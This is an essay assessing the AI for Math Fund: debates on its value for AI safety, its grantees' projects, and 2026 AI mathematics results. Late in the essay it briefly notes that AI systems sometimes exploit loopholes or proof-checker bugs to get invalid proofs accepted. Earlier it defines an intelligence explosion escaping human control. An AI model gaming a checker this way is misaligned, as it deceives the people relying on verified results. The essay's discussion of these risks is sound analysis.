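It is much less clear that this particular fund would help. A better library of number theory does not include a model of the electricity grid or a definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm is hard to define formally in general. A proof about the wrong world model has the same fault as a proof about the wrong definition of "even". A newsletter sympathetic to the approach, *November-December 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, listed the fund with the remark that it was "unclear how much this will help". On the Effective Altruism Forum, Rajarshi's *There is no systematic pipeline for graduate level formal* presented training people to write formal proofs as a contribution to AI safety. A commenter asked what anyone would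 use an AI that produces Lean proofs for. The LessWrong defenders needed to answer that with an example of a theorem that would make some dangerous system safer.

A critic on LessWrong called guaranteed safe AI too speculative to count in the fund's favour. The reply was that engineers already use closely related methods, and that the alternatives were worse. The first point holds for software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cites a DARPA programme that showed a decade earlier that formally verified software could be made meaningfully secure. But a guarantee about an AI system acting in the world also has to describe the world, while a software specification can often cover only the program's inputs and outputs. The second point is weak, because this plan could fail even if every other safety plan is bad, and the fund could still make AI more dangerous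 in the meantime.

The main fear was that better mathematical AI would speed up AI research. In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems improve their successors, which then improve theirs, too fast for people to keep control. A defender accepted that mathematics could plausibly contribute but thought programming ability was "a bigger deal". That may well be true, since AI research involves a lot of programming, but mathematics would still be a danger, though a smaller one.

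Mathematical and programming ability may not be separate anyway. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof can be read as a program. In Lean, for example, the proof that the sum of two even numbers, 2k and 2m, is even takes in k and m and returns k + m, along with evidence that doubling it gives the right total. The guaranteed-safe-AI newsletter treats progress in automated mathematics as a leading indicator for automated software engineering on these grounds, though its author admits that the argument is "a little cheeky". The correspondence doesn't by itself show that a model trained on proofs will be good at writing programs, or the reverse. The newsletter's better evidence is that models' abilities in the two areas seemed to be at similar levels. If the two abilities do rise together, the defender can't make mathematical AI look safe by contrasting it with the danger of programming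 AI.

Another critic wanted safety researchers to build guarantees "into which you can plug in AI capabilities once they arise anyway". A defender answered that building them would itself require some advances in AI. ARIA's later decisions support the critic's view. In November 2025 the agency stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning for its programme. Dalrymple explained that "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for that work, more than twice the fund's opening sum, into tools for modelling and verification. If ARIA no longer thought its own machine-learning money was needed, $9.2 million spread over many small projects probably didn't bring an intelligence explosion much closer either. One of the LessWrong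 critics had likewise expected the fund at most to slightly speed up something that Google DeepMind would finish.

Funding tools instead of models can still help improve the models, however. ARIA plans to release its tools openly so that AI companies can use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. Dalrymple presents this as a benefit, since a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of test cases. A reader who fears faster AI progress could see the same plan as a reason for concern, and that concern would apply equally to open tools paid for by the AI for Math Fund.

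One critic also expected the money to draw mathematically minded researchers into thinking about AI capabilities, and to attract mostly those who wanted to go "full-steam-ahead". The commenter gave no evidence about who would apply, and some likely applicants, such as the Lean users on Zulip, were already building AI tools. But the fund's business-as-usual test makes the worry harder to dismiss, because the better Renaissance applied it, the more the money would support AI work that would not otherwise happen.

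## What had come of the launch by December 2026?

Renaissance had planned to choose the first winners in April 2025, but it announced them on 17 September, about five months late. At least some of the delay was in choosing the winners, since EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, says its award was approved in summer 2025. According to the University of Cambridge, the fund received 280 submissions and made 29 awards. XTX Markets had doubled its contribution to $18 million because so many of the applications were good. Tao gave the same reason in his post about the awards.

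Of the 280 submissions, 29 (10.4 percent) won funding. The average award was about $620,000, against a maximum of $1 million. At that average, the original $9.2 million would have paid for 15 projects, so the extra money probably doubled the number of winners. The 280 submissions are weaker evidence of demand than they appear, since the first stage was only a short web form and some applicants may not have had a worked-out project.

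### What the winners set out to build

Kevin Buzzard's award at Imperial has produced one of the clearest results so far. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* promises "hundreds" of formal statements of recent theorems from top journals. The team mainly writes the statements and the definitions they need, leaving the proofs to others. By October 2026 it had stated 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field. *The Annals Challenge*, a post on Buzzard's Xena blog, puts this at around 20 percent of the papers the journal has published since 2020.

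Fifty statements is well short of hundreds, though the two-year grant had time left to run. The remaining theorems may well be harder. Some concern objects such as the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold, and someone must define such an object in Lean, along with everything the definition depends on, before anyone can state a theorem about it. The team has already had many new definitions accepted into Mathlib. Other people can use these in their own theorems, so the definitions may turn out to be more valuable than the 50 statements.

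David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia are working to connect Mathlib to the L-Functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB), an online encyclopedia of number theory. The LMFDB has more than a billion statements about particular mathematical objects, thousands of times as many as Mathlib has theorems. The team will define precisely what the entries mean and make them available in Mathlib as assertions that still lack a formal proof, rather than prove them all in Lean. A mathematician or an AI system can then search the entries, build an argument on the useful ones, and formalize only those.

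MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery* describes a step in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles's argument uses the prime number 3 and, if that doesn't work for a particular elliptic curve, switches to 5. Any curve for which both primes fail would correspond to a rational point (one whose coordinates are fractions) on another curve, called X₀(15). Computer algebra shows that X₀(15) has only finitely many rational points and that none of them comes from the kind of elliptic curve Wiles was considering, so one of the two primes always works. This is easy to compute, but no one could realistically prove it with pencil and paper, and it may be hard to formalize.

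An error in the database would carry over into any proof that relied on it, but Lean lists a theorem's assumptions, so a careful reader could at least see which entries to check.

EPFL's award is for translating whole mathematical documents into Lean. Its system starts from a "blueprint", a plan that splits a long proof into small statements and records which depend on which. The group lists a paper on evaluating candidate proofs more efficiently, accepted by a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It also lists LeanFlow Web, a browser workspace for Lean with an AI assistant. EPFL planned to use the workspace in November 2026 at a week-long event on formalizing sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal spheres can fill space.

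A translation of a whole document can satisfy the kernel and still be of little use to the people who wanted it, as happened with sphere packing. Maryna Viazovska, who solved the problem in eight dimensions, is a member of the EPFL project. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used its AI system to complete a formalization that another team had been working on. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the original team tried to clean up the AI's code for the eight-dimensional result but found it better to discard the code and start again, still with plenty of help from AI.

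The project closest to Kalil's "copilot" is for Isabelle rather than Lean. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes "Copilots for Isabelle", a collaboration with the University of Copenhagen and King's College London. Andrei Popescu, who leads the project, blames the slow adoption of proof assistants mainly on the effort of writing fully formal proofs. The team aims to build a system that combines the versatility of a language model with the logical rigour of a proof assistant.

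Other winners took on more speculative work. Jamie Vicary and Pietro Liò at Cambridge hope to go beyond copilots by designing neural networks around ideas from category theory and sheaf theory, two abstract branches of mathematics. Raghu Meka of UCLA and Pravesh Kothari of Princeton are developing algorithms that search for proofs. They will first test the algorithms on logical formulas, then apply machine learning to Sidorenko's conjecture, a major open problem in combinatorics.

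The announcements from MIT, Sheffield, Cambridge and UCLA describe plans and contain no results. Grants could last two years, so it was too early in December 2026 to call any of these projects a failure.

### How the awards compare with what Lean users wanted

Several awards match requests that Kim Morrison and others had made on the Lean forum. LeanAide, which translates ordinary language into Lean, is close to the `#formalize` command on Morrison's list. "Domain Specific Documentation for Mathlib" is the kind of work that universities seldom reward. According to Renaissance Philanthropy, winners have also been connecting Lean to Macaulay2, a computer algebra system, as the original call had suggested. Like Morrison, the winner Anton Leykin wanted practical tools, and told Georgia Tech that the grant was a chance to "move beyond the hype".

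None of the titles on Renaissance Philanthropy's list of winners mentions premise selection, the counterexample finder Plausible, or a replacement for the Lean REPL. This is only weak evidence that the fund neglected them, because it is hard to tell from titles such as "Vellum", "Sketchpad" and "DEEPER" what a project covers.

Morrison's request for an index of unfinished proofs has a clearer outcome. A project called SorryDB now collects them from public Lean code, and a member of the EPFL team took part in a hackathon for it in October 2025. SorryDB isn't among the titles on the winners' list either, so it may have been built without the fund's money.

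### Gerko's gift and the cost of maintenance

The largest sum for maintenance came from outside the fund. In July 2025, before Renaissance had announced any winners, Gerko gave $5 million each to Lean FRO and Mathlib. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, Lean FRO would use its half to make Lean easier to use through natural language, and Mathlib would use its half to add more mathematics, along with definitions useful in programming.

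The new Mathlib Initiative planned from the start to hire people, Oliver Nash told Lean users in *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*, a forum thread that Massot (2025) opened. Reviewing was an obvious job for them. When the initiative's *Roadmap* for its first year appeared, Mathlib had over 1.9 million lines of code by more than 500 contributors, and volunteers had been reviewing the additions. The initiative aims for a response within a week in 90 percent of review rounds. It could meet this target and still leave a long queue, because a contribution may need several rounds and its author may take weeks to reply between them.

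The gift doesn't fund maintenance permanently, even for Lean itself. Convergent Research, Lean FRO's parent organisation, describes a five-year mission that began in July 2023 and is meant to lead to "long-term self-sustainability". Lean FRO will therefore need another donor or another source of income by about mid-2028.

The fund's second round was modestly better for the smaller tools that grantees build. Renaissance invited proposals for "feature builds" and "upgrades" as well as new ideas, so developers could apply for money to improve existing tools. Routine repairs after each new version of Lean would still be hard to present as an upgrade.

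### The second round

Tao had expected another call for applications before the end of 2025. It came in March 2026, when XTX added $13.5 million and brought the fund's total to $31.5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy's release is dated 5 March 2025, which must be a mistake, because it describes the 2025 winners and gives 30 March 2026 as the closing date.

Of the new money, $10.5 million was for grants between $100,000 and $1 million. If the average grant stayed at $620,000, that would pay for about 17 projects. Renaissance planned to invite full proposals by early May and make decisions in August 2026.

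Renaissance does not appear to have announced any winners by early December. The first round was late too, by five months, and EPFL's award shows that Renaissance can approve a project well before making it public, so the delay doesn't mean the round has failed. But outsiders can't yet tell whether Renaissance changed its priorities after the events of 2026.

The other $3 million was for small grants and field building. Seed grants of up to $100,000 cover early prototypes, datasets, tools and events, and Renaissance Philanthropy considers applications as they arrive. Technion's *Renaissance Foundation*, a funding notice for the Israeli university's researchers, lists the scheme until 31 December 2026. Considering applications as they arrive suits a fast-moving field better than a competition that takes five months or more to decide.

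Renaissance Philanthropy also offered seven student placements in 2026 through its *AI for Math Summer Fellowship*. Students would spend ten weeks with first-round winners and receive $20,000 to $30,000 each. The fellowships could ease the shortage of people who know both mathematics and proof assistants, but not by much at seven placements a year.

### AI mathematics overtakes the forecast

In his April 2025 essay, *Proof Positive*, Kalil wrote that the field was still years away from AI that could produce novel proofs. Less than sixteen months later, on 1 August 2026, Willison (2026) described ten new results by an unreleased OpenAI model, on problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost of each at less than $2,000 and published Lean code with them. Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve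 at that price.

Formalization moved just as fast. In September, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written in 11 days. The proof was 13 million lines long, almost seven times the length of Mathlib a year earlier. Buzzard had a five-year grant of about £934,000 for a human-led formalization of the same theorem. Asher (2026) notes in *Formalize everything, now!* that this project aimed only to reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s.

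Mathematicians learned little about the theorem itself. Buzzard had already been 99.9 percent sure that its proof was sound. As he understood it, Anthropic's version followed the early literature faithfully and added nothing to it. Avigad and colleagues report that Buzzard praised the result but did not intend to end the human-led project, which covers a more modern proof.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The remaining 719 form 372 families of related results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). About 45 percent of the original papers, or roughly 325, came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is consistent with Lean catching such errors, though three papers are too few to prove much.

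Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns against simply trusting the rest. Lean's kernel had recently turned out to have a soundness bug that could let it accept an invalid proof, and AI systems sometimes exploit loopholes to get a proof accepted. Tests can rule out such problems, but by November nobody had run them systematically on OpenAI's collection. The older problem of translation also remained. Avigad and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's formal statements differ from the ordinary-language versions in "subtle or significant ways".

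Lean was most valuable where people could not follow the argument. OpenAI announced a proof that some solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, blow up in finite time. The written proof was mostly incomprehensible, but Avigad and colleagues say there seems to be little doubt about the result, thanks to the Lean version. They think Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, "probably has little ongoing value".

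The fund can't take much credit for any of this. The companies used their own models, and the first grantees had held their awards for only about a year.

### What the company results mean for the business-as-usual test

The fund was supposed to pay for work that would otherwise be unlikely to happen. By 2026, investors were paying for much of what the original call had listed under software. Asher records that Harmonic raised $75 million in 2024 and $120 million a year later, and that Axiom Math, which also builds AI provers, raised $200 million in March 2026. That round was more than six times the fund's total after two increases. Axiom's prover ranked first on Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public ranking of AI systems on hard problems, with 264 solved. An academic who applied in 2026 for money to build a general-purpose prover or translator would have had trouble arguing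 that nobody else would build one, and the best remaining argument would have been that the fund's version had to be open to everyone.

Later research gave more support to the case for funding shared libraries. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading AI models on 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources. For each task, a model received a proof in ordinary language and a formal statement of the result. It then had to write the proof in Lean, along with any definitions and intermediate results that Mathlib lacked. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether a model could build this missing material, and a larger Mathlib would leave less of it to build.

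However, AutoformBench also weakens the case for the fund, because it is no longer safe to assume that a dataset of formal statements needs philanthropic money. Mathematicians with experience of Lean wrote and checked all 341 target statements, almost seven times as many as the Imperial team had produced. The data are public in a repository belonging to Meta's research division, so a large company was willing to pay for expert-checked statements and give them away. The two collections aren't equivalent, since Imperial's covers recent theorems from a leading journal and has led to new definitions in Mathlib.

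AI may also take over much of the library building. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) describes two such efforts. In Formal Frontier, which the Mathlib Initiative announced, AI agents turn mathematical texts into formal libraries, 41 of which had been published by October. In Tau Ceti, AI systems write a library and other AI systems look for faults in it. Avigad and colleagues want more resources for both, and think that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years. But they worry about quality, and would rather have no formalization of a known result than a bad one. They also want mathematicians to control the tools through a nonprofit platform.

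Some of these writers have a stake in the answer, as Buzzard holds one of the fund's awards and Nash spoke for the Mathlib Initiative when it began. But their sphere-packing example is concrete, and other mathematicians have reached a similar view. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, recommends that subject experts guide how reusable formal libraries are built and maintained.

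Axiom, Anthropic and OpenAI all relied on Lean, which they did not create, and their success shows that free infrastructure can be enormously useful. It does not prove the donors right, because Lean and Mathlib were well established before the fund existed. Companies that depend on them also now have a strong reason to help pay for them. The business-as-usual test applies to the next grant, and the evidence from 2026 favours spending it on the careful review and organisation of formal mathematics rather than on producing more of it.

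By then, other donors were paying to help mathematicians cope with what AI produced, a need the launch had barely considered. On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic, made up of money and resources such as computing. It will support workshops, conferences and other work on assessing AI-assisted results and setting standards for reviewing them. OpenAI pledged $5 million of the total, nine days after releasing its manuscripts. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics as saying of OpenAI's work, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

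XTX Markets made a similar move less than two weeks later. Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026) describes the firm's gift for a Langlands Lab under Buzzard. The lab will use AI to look for new results and verify them in Lean, but it also has to write papers that other mathematicians can follow. It hopes to build free interactive tools that let them work through the arguments.
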